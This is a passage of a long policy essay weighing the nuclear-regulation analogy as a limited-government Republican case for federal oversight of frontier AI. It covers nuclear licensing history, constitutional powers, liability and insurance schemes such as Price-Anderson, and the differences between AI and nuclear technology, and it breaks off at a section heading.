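# Nuclear control as a model for federal AI oversight: the limited-government Republican case and its limits

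## Nuclear controls and frontier AI: the background

Some American conservatives who want a smaller federal government still favour federal oversight of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them defend this exception by pointing to nuclear technology, which the federal government has controlled since 1946. Scholars also look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) identifies 43 studies that do so.

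Limited government is the view that the federal government should do only the few things, such as defence, that markets, individuals and states cannot. Its supporters tend to oppose any rule that makes a business ask permission before it acts. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, is a typical application of this view to AI. Thierer argues that every big technological revolution brings calls for central political control in the name of safety, security or jobs, and that AI is only the latest.

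In May 2026, more than 60 allies of President Trump urged him to test and approve the most powerful AI models before their release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This would give the federal government a veto over private products, yet one signer, Brendan Steinhauser, was a veteran of the Tea Party, the movement against federal taxes and spending. He had directed campaigns for FreedomWorks, a group that advocated limited government, and had been the lead organiser of the Taxpayer March on Washington in 2009.

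Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas who had sat on OpenAI's board, made the nuclear comparison earlier. Axios' *First AI plan in Republican primary* (2023) reported that he was the first candidate in the 2024 presidential race to publish an AI plan. The plan called for licensing, and in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* Hurd likened the permit he wanted for powerful models to the one a company needs "to build a nuclear power plant or a parking lot".

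Nuclear technology is probably the chosen precedent because it is the awkward case for anyone who says that government should never decide who may use a technology. Few conservatives would let a private firm keep plutonium on whatever terms it liked, so a politician who can put AI in the same class as plutonium need not reopen the argument about the size of government. Democrats draw the same comparison. Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*, reported that the Colorado senator would regulate the top models like nuclear weapons and airplanes. But a Republican sceptic needs the comparison to justify having federal rules at all, while a Democrat who already accepts broad federal regulation needs it only to argue about how strict the rules should be.

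Republican leaders disagree about whether AI needs such rules. On 14 September 2026 John Thune, the Senate majority leader, asked for a "light touch" but said that guardrails on the most advanced models made sense to him (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). That morning Trump had posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

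### Three systems under one name

"Nuclear regulation" covers three separate systems, and a politician who cites it may mean any of them. Scholars also use the analogy in different ways. Hatz, who calls it "not monolithic", found that some studies compare AI with the bomb and the arms race, others look to treaties and international inspectors, and a newer group borrows from the safety rules for power stations.

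Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Licensing requires a regulator to approve an activity before it begins.

| System | Forbids | Permits | Inspects | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of weapons and fissile material | Private possession of nuclear weapons; holding fissile material without federal authority | Weapons work by government contractors; some civilian use of fissile material under licence | Guards, stores and material accounts | Department of Energy (weapons production), the armed forces (deployed weapons), Nuclear Regulatory Commission (civilian material) |
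| International nonproliferation | The spread of nuclear weapons to further states | Peaceful nuclear programmes, open to inspection | Nuclear material and sites in member states without nuclear weapons | The treaty's member states, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as inspector |
| Reactor licensing | Building or running a reactor without approval | Private ownership and operation of power plants | Design, construction and daily operation | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |

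Weapons control comes closest to prohibition. A company can work on a warhead only as the government's contractor. The law also controls information, under a rule with no exact equivalent in other American industries. Data on weapon design counts as secret from the moment anyone writes it down, even if that person has never worked for the government.

Nonproliferation policy aims to stop nuclear weapons, and the means of making them, from spreading to more states or groups. Its main treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a pledge of disarmament talks. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that promise through safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection that would show whether a state had diverted material to weapons. The agency cannot punish violations,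 but reports them to its member governments and the United Nations Security Council, which decide how to respond. Countries that sell nuclear equipment also impose their own export controls.

Reactor licensing is meant to prevent accidents rather than to keep owners from building weapons. The regulator requires the owner to prove that a plant is safe before it runs, and then keeps its own inspectors on site. Critics blame this system for much of the cost of American nuclear power.

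The Republican proposals seem to draw on more than one of these three. Hurd's permit corresponds to reactor licensing, and the mention of a parking lot makes it sound like routine paperwork. His plan also includes strict limits on exports of sensitive AI technology, which correspond to nonproliferation. In their letter, Trump's allies ask for approval before release, which also resembles licensing. None of these proposals would put AI under the near-total ban that applies to warheads. Yet the comparison is persuasive because of the bomb, so it helps to notice when an argument uses the danger of weapons to justify rules taken from power stations.

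### From government monopoly to licensed business

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 established a federal monopoly. It created a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, to take over the wartime bomb project and own the country's fissile material and the plants that made it. Private firms could take part only under contract. In the same year, the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, proposing that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it. Hatz notes that researchers mostly treat the episode as a warning, though some also value it as proof that governments once took very ambitious plans seriously.

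The American monopoly on the bomb ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican who became president in 1953, changed US nuclear policy. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations that December, he proposed an international agency that would collect fissile material from the nuclear powers and use it for electricity, farming and medicine. A Republican Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies build, own and operate reactors under federal licence.

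Private companies entered the nuclear industry on terms that Washington set and with substantial federal help, so the early industry was not a free market subject only to safety regulation. The government owned reactor fuel until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. In 1957 Congress also capped operators' liability for accidents and promised public money on top of their private insurance.

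The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 and over time became more of an inspectorate than the fuel bank Eisenhower had described. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards. In the United States, Congress decided in 1974 that one body should not both promote and regulate nuclear power, and it split up the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation in January 1975, and the weapons work eventually went to the Department of Energy, created in 1977.

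For a Republican who distrusts regulation, 1954 is an attractive precedent because a Republican president opened the nuclear field to business while keeping it under federal control. The party has therefore accepted federal licensing alongside private enterprise before. But the 1954 licence loosened restrictions by letting companies into a field that the law had closed to them. Private companies already build frontier AI without needing permission, so a licence would add a restriction where none exists. Hatz lists the contrast between early state control of nuclear technology and private dominance of AI among the differences that researchers raise most consistently. No private nuclear industry was operating freely before 1954, so that history offers no example of Washington imposing a licence on one.

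### Frontier models, compute and weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software or answer a question about chemistry. Developers train a model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the model performs well on the examples and tasks they give it. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored as a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

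Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, distinguish FLOP from FLOPS, the number of these operations a machine performs each second. A cluster of chips that sustained 10^20 FLOPS would perform 10^25 FLOP in 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take ten times as long, between eleven and twelve days.

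Lawmakers have used those totals to set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10^26. Compute thresholds are appealing because a company can estimate the figure before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Compute has also tracked progress in the field. The amount used to train the top models grew by a factor of about 1.5 billion in fourteen years, according to figures Al Ramiah and colleagues cite.

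A fixed threshold goes out of date, though. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a model below the threshold next year may match one that was above it this year. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly and test models on broad benchmarks to see when it needs to change. They go well beyond oversight and want governments to be able to stop training above a ceiling altogether. One of them belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development. They name the nonproliferation treaty and its inspectors as one model for their proposal.

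The strongest models of late 2026 work as agents that, given a goal, plan the steps, write and run the software they need and check the results, often on jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. People in Washington have been most alarmed by these models' skill with software. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). Such a model is dual-use, meaning that it has both peaceful and harmful uses. The same ability that lets a bank find and repair holes in its systems could help a thief break in.

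Anthropic limited the model to selected customers. The news reached a House roundtable that month, described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the AI race might amount to "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, did not think AI was going to kill anyone in the room, but wanted the federal government to fund serious safety research.

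### The argument in four premises

Politicians usually offer the nuclear comparison in a sentence or two. Spelled out, the argument behind it has four premises:

1. Limited government still assigns some dangers to Washington.
2. Nuclear technology is an accepted case of such a danger.
3. Advanced AI is like nuclear technology in the ways that matter.
4. Nuclear-style controls would work on AI at an acceptable cost to liberty.

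If all four hold, a believer in limited government can support federal oversight of frontier models without giving up the general view.

More than one argument supports the first premise. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, who belonged to the hard-line Freedom Caucus when she served in the House, told Raw Story in *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* that she accepts a federal role because AI is interstate commerce. Her argument settles which level of government should act, but it does not show that AI is dangerous, and someone could agree with it and still want very light rules. The nuclear comparison relies on a different argument, that Washington should act because the danger is a matter of national defence.

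In the second premise, "accepted" means different things for the three systems. Hardly anyone in American politics wants private nuclear weapons, but plenty of conservatives think that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has regulated reactors badly. The premise is therefore strongest for weapons control and weakest for licensing, which is the part that Hurd and the signers of the May letter would copy.

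Most of the dispute is over the third premise. According to Hatz, researchers justify the comparison by the scale of possible harm, the dual uses and the strategic stakes. They also point out that software is intangible, that AI changes much faster, that outsiders would struggle to verify what a developer is doing, and that no event has produced agreement about the risk as Hiroshima did. Both lists can be right, because a technology may be as dangerous as the bomb and the same controls may still not work on it. The fourth premise therefore has to be separate.

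That last premise contains two claims, one about whether the controls would work and one about their downsides. A conservative can accept the argument up to this point and still reject this premise. The Washington Stand, the news outlet of the Christian conservative Family Research Council, argues that a government able to approve or deny advanced AI systems would gain extraordinary leverage over speech, information and the economy. Its evidence includes the Internal Revenue Service's treatment of groups in the Tea Party, the movement Steinhauser helped to organise. The objection is stronger for AI than it was for reactors, because a regulator that rejects a power plant affects the supply of electricity, while one that rejects a general-purpose model decides what tools people may use to read, write and argue, including about the government.

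## The limited-government argument for a federal role

The limited-government arguments for a federal role are older than the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Some come from the Constitution and the essays that defended it. Others come from classical liberals, who hold that individuals and markets should make most decisions and that the state needs a good reason to coerce anyone. Both traditions support the view that the federal government should handle some dangers, but both also contain warnings that supporters of AI oversight have to answer.

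### Powers that the Constitution gives to Congress

Article I, Section 8 of the Constitution lists the powers of Congress, which include providing for the common defence, raising armies, declaring war, punishing offences against the law of nations, and regulating commerce with foreign countries and among the states. Section 10 bars the states from making treaties and requires them to get Congress's consent to keep troops or warships in peacetime. Federal control of nuclear weapons fits this text easily. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress relied on both its defence and commerce powers, declaring atomic energy vital to the common defence and finding that the use of nuclear material affects interstate and foreign commerce.

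In the Federalist papers, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay urged New York to ratify the Constitution. Madison called the federal powers "few and defined" in No. 45 and expected the new government to use them mainly on war, peace, negotiation and foreign commerce. No. 42 defends the power over interstate commerce as a way to stop states from taxing goods that pass through them. Hamilton went further in No. 23, arguing that the power over defence should have no fixed limit because "it is impossible to foresee or define the extent and variety of national exigencies". His argument explains how a constitution written in 1787 could cover the atomic bomb, but it is awkward for limited government because it offers no grounds for rejecting a programme that its backers call defence.

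Frazier (2025), a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, applied these essays to AI in testimony to a House subcommittee. He argued that the development of frontier models is a national matter, while states should govern how people use the models within their borders. As a defence example, he said that AI has made it easier for bad actors to create and use bioweapons, and that countermeasures have not kept pace. He added that a developer cannot afford fifty separate training runs, so one state's rule about training changes the model that everyone else gets. But Frazier was trying to keep states from regulating frontier development, so his argument, like Senator Lummis's, establishes only which level of government may act.

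Lummis relies on the commerce power, which the Supreme Court has read broadly. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Court let Congress limit the wheat that a farmer grew to feed his own animals. Under that reading, Congress can almost certainly regulate a company that sells a model in every state. But many conservatives think the Court decided *Wickard* wrongly, and an argument that would justify regulating so much else will not persuade them that AI is a special case. Defence is the better constitutional argument for someone who wants an exception for AI and not a general licence to regulate.

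### Harm to people outside the bargain

In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) gave the classical liberal case for government intervention when actions have "neighbourhood effects", meaning effects on other people whom it is not feasible to charge or compensate. A man who pollutes a stream in effect forces the people downstream to exchange good water for bad. Finding and paying each of them may be impossible, so the government may have a role. But Friedman cautioned that officials find these effects as hard to measure as anyone else does, and that every intervention has a neighbourhood effect of its own, the threat to freedom, which should be counted against it.

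Friedman's discussion of medical licences is surprisingly relevant to AI. He thought the state had no ground to intervene when an incompetent doctor harmed only the patient, but that the argument for intervention became serious if the doctor started an epidemic that harmed other people. He still opposed licensing doctors, largely because the profession had used licences to keep out competitors. A conservative could draw on his reasoning to justify concern about an AI-assisted epidemic, but it gives little support for requiring permits as the remedy.

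Friedrich Hayek cared more about the character of government action than its volume, according to *Hayek's The Constitution of Liberty* (2016), a summary from the IEA, a free-market think tank in London. In *The Road to Serfdom*, he wrote that every law restricts freedom somewhat, but that under the rule of law people know the rules in advance and can plan around them, while "ad hoc action" leaves them at the mercy of officials. He even accepted licences for trades such as selling poisons and firearms, provided that anyone who met the stated qualifications could get one and could appeal a refusal to an independent court.

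That proviso gives a fairly exact standard for AI oversight. A law could meet it if regulators published their safety tests beforehand and applied them to every developer above a compute threshold, and if a court could review each refusal. Letting an official approve models case by case, without having to disclose the grounds, would violate the standard even if the law covered very few models.

### Why the courts may not deter a catastrophe

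Free-market writers usually prefer lawsuits to regulators. A company that has to pay for the harm its product does will spend money to make the product safer, without the government having to tell it how. According to the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, this theory holds only if the damages equal the value of the harm.

A company cannot pay more than it owns, so a large enough harm breaks the condition. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay the full award "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this changes behaviour. Let *x* be the cost of the care a company takes, *p(x)* the chance of an accident given that care, *L* the loss if the accident happens and *A* the company's assets. Society does best when *x* minimises

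*x + p(x)L*.

A company that is liable for every accident it causes, and that weighs risks by their average cost, will instead minimise

*x + p(x)A*

whenever *A* is smaller than *L*, because *A* is all it can lose. It stops adding safety measures once another dollar of care would save it less than a dollar of its own expected loss. At that point another dollar would still prevent about *L/A* dollars of expected harm to everyone.

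Suppose, for illustration, that a firm is worth $500 billion and its model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion a year. The firm can lose no more than its $500 billion, so its expected liability is at most 0.001 × $500 billion, or $0.5 billion a year, a twentieth of society's expected loss. Suppose also that a safety measure costing $2 billion a year would halve the risk. It would spare society $5 billion a year in expected harm but save the firm at most $0.25 billion, so a firm that considered only its legal liability would reject it.

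A company's limited assets also affect its decision to start a dangerous activity. In Shavell's example, a power company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses because it would never have to pay more than it owns.

Shavell considered several remedies, and none works in every case. Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for its risk in advance through the premium. It also leads the company to take proper care, but only if the insurer can observe that care and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, full coverage removes the reason to be careful. Shavell (2005) pointed out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets can shut poorer firms out of an activity they ought to be free to pursue. Direct safety regulation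 does not depend on a company's ability to pay for the harm it causes, but its quality depends on how well the regulator knows what to require. A conservative could reasonably try insurance before regulation.

### What Congress did for nuclear power

Congress faced this problem in the 1950s, when utilities did not want to own reactors if one accident could ruin them, and insurers would not cover the full possible loss. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor owners accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. In return, the law caps what they can owe.

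The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts for each layer of coverage. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance, which in 2025 cost a site with one reactor about $1.1 million a year on average, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in an industry pool share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, including for the 94 reactors not involved in the accident. The pool adds up to $15 billion. A possible 5% surcharge brings the total to about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. The owners pay into the pool after the accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full sum would take more than six years.

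If losses exceeded the cap, Congress would decide whether to cover the excess and where to find the money. The act guarantees victims this procedure but no particular sum above the cap. No American accident has come near the limit. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million, including living expenses they advanced to evacuated families. Congress has extended the scheme to the end of 2065.

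Free-market critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares utilities the cost of insuring against the worst accidents, which makes nuclear electricity look cheaper than it is. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at an American site would be capped at $47.8 billion, so owners would not have to pay for nearly half of such a loss.

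Defenders reply that victims get an assured source of money, perhaps sooner than through an ordinary lawsuit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, adds that the scheme has earned the government a modest net revenue. That revenue is a weak answer to the critics, because a guarantee has value even when nobody calls on it, just as fire insurance does in a year without a fire. A better reply is that bankruptcy already caps every company's liability. A small utility could never pay $16.3 billion alone, so the pool is a clear gain over ordinary law for its neighbours. The critics are right, however, about owners rich enough to pay more than the cap.

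### Carrying nuclear liability over to AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a version of this bargain for frontier developers. For "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, the developer alone would be liable up to a cap, whether or not it had been careless, and it would have to carry insurance. Trout expects the insurers to act partly as regulators. Because they would have too few past disasters to set prices from statistics, they would have to study how accidents might happen and inspect the companies. They would also have to pool their money, as American Nuclear Insurers does for reactors, which would leave no rival insurer to free-ride on their safety research.

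The nuclear industry gives this hope some support. Utilities that share an insurance mutual must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects itself. After one utility failed to heed the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost the job. This kind of private discipline would appeal to a limited-government conservative, but the threat of federal action backed it, and Trout does not propose insurance as a full substitute for regulation.

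The cap is harder to defend for AI than for reactors. Trout argues that it should be well above what the developer could pay, but also that raising it far beyond about $200 billion would probably reduce AI development without making developers more careful. These two aims conflict for a very rich firm. In the illustrative case above, a $200 billion cap would cut the $500 billion firm's expected liability from $0.5 billion a year to $0.2 billion, giving it less reason to be careful than if only bankruptcy limited its liability.

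Trout has since changed his mind. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), he now thinks the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders distort decisions more than a lack of assets does. He puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that much from their own resources, while several start-ups probably could not. But he guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently even if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He now proposes a narrow mandate for a few major developers to insure catastrophic risks, ideally through a mutual they own together. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research.

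This revision does not make ordinary liability work for the largest disasters. Twenty billion dollars is 0.2% of the $10 trillion in the example, and the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers, about $1.1 trillion by Trout's figures, would cover roughly a ninth of it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) therefore proposes that the government charge developers for the risk that nobody can insure. Trout argues that the federal government already carries this risk, because it could not credibly refuse to help after a national disaster. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on the danger that experts estimate in a regular survey. Trout wants to avoid a mistake in the nuclear scheme, which based indemnity fees on a plant's maximum power, so an owner could lower the fee by building a smaller reactor but not by running one more safely.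 If a disaster destroyed the government too, nobody would be left to pay claims, so the fee could serve only as a deterrent.

Other writers use the nuclear model with reservations. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats civilian nuclear power as the closest parallel for AI liability and distinguishes this parallel from comparisons with the arms race, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) notes that the parties may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident". A release of radiation is fairly easy to recognise, but a court may struggle to decide whether a model caused a loss if a criminal used its advice along with a textbook and a stolen password.

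*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes an arrangement in which the government would absorb losses above a layer of private insurance and could demand security measures and transparency in exchange. This resembles the 1957 deal with nuclear utilities, but Washington would have less leverage because AI developers have already built their models without protection, which utilities wanted before they would build. Congress would therefore probably have to compel developers to join.

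### Fear of concentrated power

Apart from the risk of accidents, some conservatives support oversight because they fear that advanced AI will concentrate power in a few companies and in the government those companies work with. Steinhauser, the Tea Party veteran who signed the May 2026 letter, made this argument the year before in Townhall's *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI*. He warned that "Big Tech and Big Government" could use AI together to track people and silence dissent, and recalled the National Security Agency spying scandal of 2013. A column from the office of Rep. Davidson, an Ohio Republican, similarly warns about federal agencies buying personal data they would otherwise need a warrant to get.

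The argument is strong because it appeals to the same distrust that makes these conservatives oppose regulation, but it does not lead naturally to a nuclear-style regulator. If the danger is that officials and large firms will know too much about everyone, the direct remedy is to restrict what they may collect, as Davidson's concern with warrants and privacy suggests. A federal office with the power to approve models would do little to stop surveillance, and officials and firms could use it to trade favours.

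An overseer would also acquire some of the power that Steinhauser fears. In *Book Review*, published in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, Lemieux (2026) worries that "whimsical commands and threats" are replacing ordinary regulation in America. An official who can delay a company's most valuable product can get a favour without issuing a formal order. In nuclear history, for example, the Atomic Energy Commission took away J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954. He had led the wartime bomb laboratory and later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Department of Energy annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death, citing a flawed process.

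Supporters can answer with Hayek's safeguards of public standards and an independent court, and with an expiry date that forces Congress to vote again, which Trout recommends for his insurance scheme. These would reduce the danger, but they would work less well where the evidence is secret, as it often is in national security, because a company cannot easily challenge a finding it is not allowed to read.

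"National security" has a poor record as a limit on government. In 1954, the same year it opened nuclear power to business, Congress declared wool a strategic commodity and began subsidising wool growers, and it didn't vote to end the subsidies until 1993. It put "defence" in the names of a highway programme in 1956 and a college loan programme in 1958. Each of these had some connection with defence, but so does almost everything else a country makes or teaches. Courts sometimes reject the national-security argument, as the Supreme Court did in 1952 after President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War, but a conservative who relies on judges alone to keep the exception small is taking a considerable risk.

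### A test to keep the exception narrow

Hayek had a reason for wanting a fixed test. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *F.A. Hayek*, he argued that people rarely know what they lose by restricting freedom, so anyone who decides each case on its apparent merits will overrate central direction. A believer in limited government could therefore require a danger to meet four conditions before Washington controls a technology in advance:

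1. **Scale:** one event could harm people across the country.
2. **Irreversibility:** nobody could undo most of the damage afterwards.
3. **No private remedy:** lawsuits, contracts and insurance could neither deter the harm nor pay for it.
4. **No state remedy:** a state could not protect its own residents by acting alone.

Nuclear weapons meet all four conditions. Reactors are a closer call, because insurance can pay for the smaller accidents and a plant stands in a single state. Nuclear law already contains something like the scale condition. Since 1959, Congress has allowed states to take over federal regulation of radioactive materials, such as hospital isotopes, in quantities too small to sustain a nuclear chain reaction.

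| Case | Scale | Irreversible | No private remedy | No state remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-designed pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbots used by children | No single national event | Sometimes | Usually no | No |
| Job losses | Possibly | Partly | Depends on the meaning of "harm" | Partly |

An AI-designed pathogen is the clearest case for federal action. An epidemic would cross state lines within days, the deaths would be irreversible, and neither the attacker nor the developer could pay for the losses. Congress would still have to choose what to control. Regulating the companies that make DNA to order might do more good than licensing AI models, and a believer in limited government should prefer whichever restricts fewer people.

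Chatbots can do terrible harm to a child, and that harm may be irreversible. But the family can usually identify the company and sue it, and a state can set rules for a service that companies offer to its residents. The state could also require chatbot companies to carry insurance in case a small one could not pay damages, just as most states require it of drivers. Friedman did not extend his case for freedom of choice to children, so a classical liberal can support strict protection here. Under the test, that protection does not have to come from a federal regulator acting before release.

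Job losses expose a flaw in the test's wording. A worker whose employer switches to AI has no one to sue, so the case seems to meet the condition about private remedies. Classical liberals would object that the worker has lost a customer, as a candle-maker did when the neighbours bought electric lamps, and has not been wronged. The test works only if "harm" means injury to people or property, not losses from competition. Job losses then fail it, even if vast and even if the country decides to help the workers through taxes and spending. Steinhauser lists job loss beside bioweapons among his reasons for action, so his case for oversight is broader than this test would allow.

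The four conditions also omit probability, which matters more than any of them for AI. If the yearly chance of the $10 trillion disaster is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the expected loss falls from $10 billion a year to $10 million, less than a federal agency would cost to run. Congress knew in 1954 that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city, because two cities had been destroyed that way in 1945. A conservative who applies the test to AI has to add a fifth condition, some evidence that the danger is real, and decide how much evidence to require before any disaster has happened.

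## How closely advanced AI resembles nuclear technology

A list of differences between AI and nuclear technology cannot settle the third premise. Some differences remove a reason for federal oversight, but others show only that a particular nuclear rule would fail if Congress copied it. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that the differences matter more than the similarities and that nuclear-style controls would not prevent the most dangerous uses of AI. Yet they want governments to consider making developers assess a commercial model's risks in a secure facility before release, much as laboratories do for dangerous biological research.

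Two well-known critiques of the nuclear model, by Stewart (2023) in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* and by Afina and Lewis (2023) in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, were responses specifically to calls for a world body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A Republican could agree with these critics about that body and still want an office in Washington to test a few AI models.

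### Scale and irreversibility

A nuclear weapon kills directly, and people have long known how a nuclear war might unfold. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) pointed to well-defined scenarios in which states fire hundreds or thousands of warheads and cause a nuclear winter. He thought accounts of an AI catastrophe were not yet as detailed or rigorous.

AI usually needs more steps to do harm than nuclear technology does. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, writes that the harm comes "downstream", when people use a released model for malicious ends. Someone still has to grow the pathogen or break into the power grid, and each step is another chance to stop the attack. A sceptic can fairly ask why Washington shouldn't guard laboratory supplies and the grid instead of overseeing the model. This difference weakens the case for overseeing models,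 and weakens it more if the later steps are easy to guard.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) extends the objection by arguing that AI is only one of several things that help a country acquire weapons of mass destruction. Having more physics PhDs also helps, and nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons. The comparison is right in one respect, because only the risk that AI adds counts. If the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic were 1% without AI and 1.2% with it, perfect control of AI would remove only the extra 0.2 percentage points. But a doctorate takes years and trains one person, whereas a company can offer the same model to millions of people in a day, including some who could not get into a university.

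AI may be harder to reverse than nuclear technology. South Africa built nuclear weapons and later dismantled all of them, but nobody could eliminate a model once strangers had copied its weights. A government that wants to prevent the harm therefore has to act before the weights get out. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) bases the nuclear comparison on this kind of irreversibility, and sees AI as resembling nuclear technology in its consequences rather than its physics.

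### Dual use and general purpose

Both technologies have peaceful and harmful uses, but Klyman and Piliero argue that only nuclear technology has a clear line between them. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and US agreements with nearly 50 countries rely on this distinction. But the same AI model that helps a chemist design a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

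The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is less clear than it may seem. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to about 4% for a power station or about 90% for a bomb, and France extracts plutonium from spent fuel to make more reactor fuel. According to RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, most proliferation crises arose because the parties disagreed about where the line was, and the accepted thresholds were the result of political, legal and technical negotiation. So the absence of an obvious line in AI today does not prove that governments could never agree on one. But nuclear negotiators could measure things such as the percentage of enrichment. A compute threshold also gives AI regulators a number, but it indicates how capable a model may be, not what anyone will do with it.

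The breadth of AI's uses is a bigger problem for the comparison. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, by AI Frontiers' figure, and its most important geopolitical use is the bomb. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes the value of nuclear weapons as purely military, while AI is also extremely valuable to business. A rule that delayed every reactor would leave most of the economy alone, but one that delayed every AI model would affect hospitals, schools and small firms. AI's many ordinary uses make oversight more disruptive, though they don't make its worst uses any less dangerous. This gives believers in limited government a strong reason to confine federal rules to a few models and a few dangerous abilities.

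AI Frontiers proposes overseeing AI through the bodies that already govern particular uses, from consumer products to bank loans. That works well when the harm falls within one industry. A bank regulator can judge a model that approves loans, but if a model finds flaws in software used by banks, hospitals and power companies, no single one of their regulators covers it.

### Rivalry with another power

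People who want the federal government to lead on AI often draw the Cold War comparison. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) recalls Eisenhower's warning that the Soviet Union also had the bomb, and calls for clear federal rules to secure American leadership and manage proliferation. Rivalry with China does support treating AI as a matter of defence, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

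Nuclear history gives much weaker support to an AI licence. Reactor licensing never slowed the American arsenal, because the government had its warheads built under a separate system. An AI licence would apply to the same companies the country relies on to stay ahead of China. Delaying them might still be worth it, but nuclear history offers little help in judging that.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how it benefits a country. AI Frontiers argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even a crude one transforms its position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. A country that trails by six months in AI still has most of the benefits. The article allows that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but calls the idea unproven. If AI's value does rise gradually, a short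 delay for testing would do less harm than a delay in getting the first bomb would have done in 1945. The difference that critics use against the analogy therefore helps the case for modest oversight.

A race also affects how much a safety rule helps. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. If a safety measure halves the risk of any given system, but the leading developer responds by deploying a less finished one that would be three times as risky without the measure, the total risk rises by half. In the model, the danger is also particularly high when competitors are closely matched. A federal rule could stop American companies from cutting corners to beat one another, but it could not bind a Chinese competitor.

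### Private ownership

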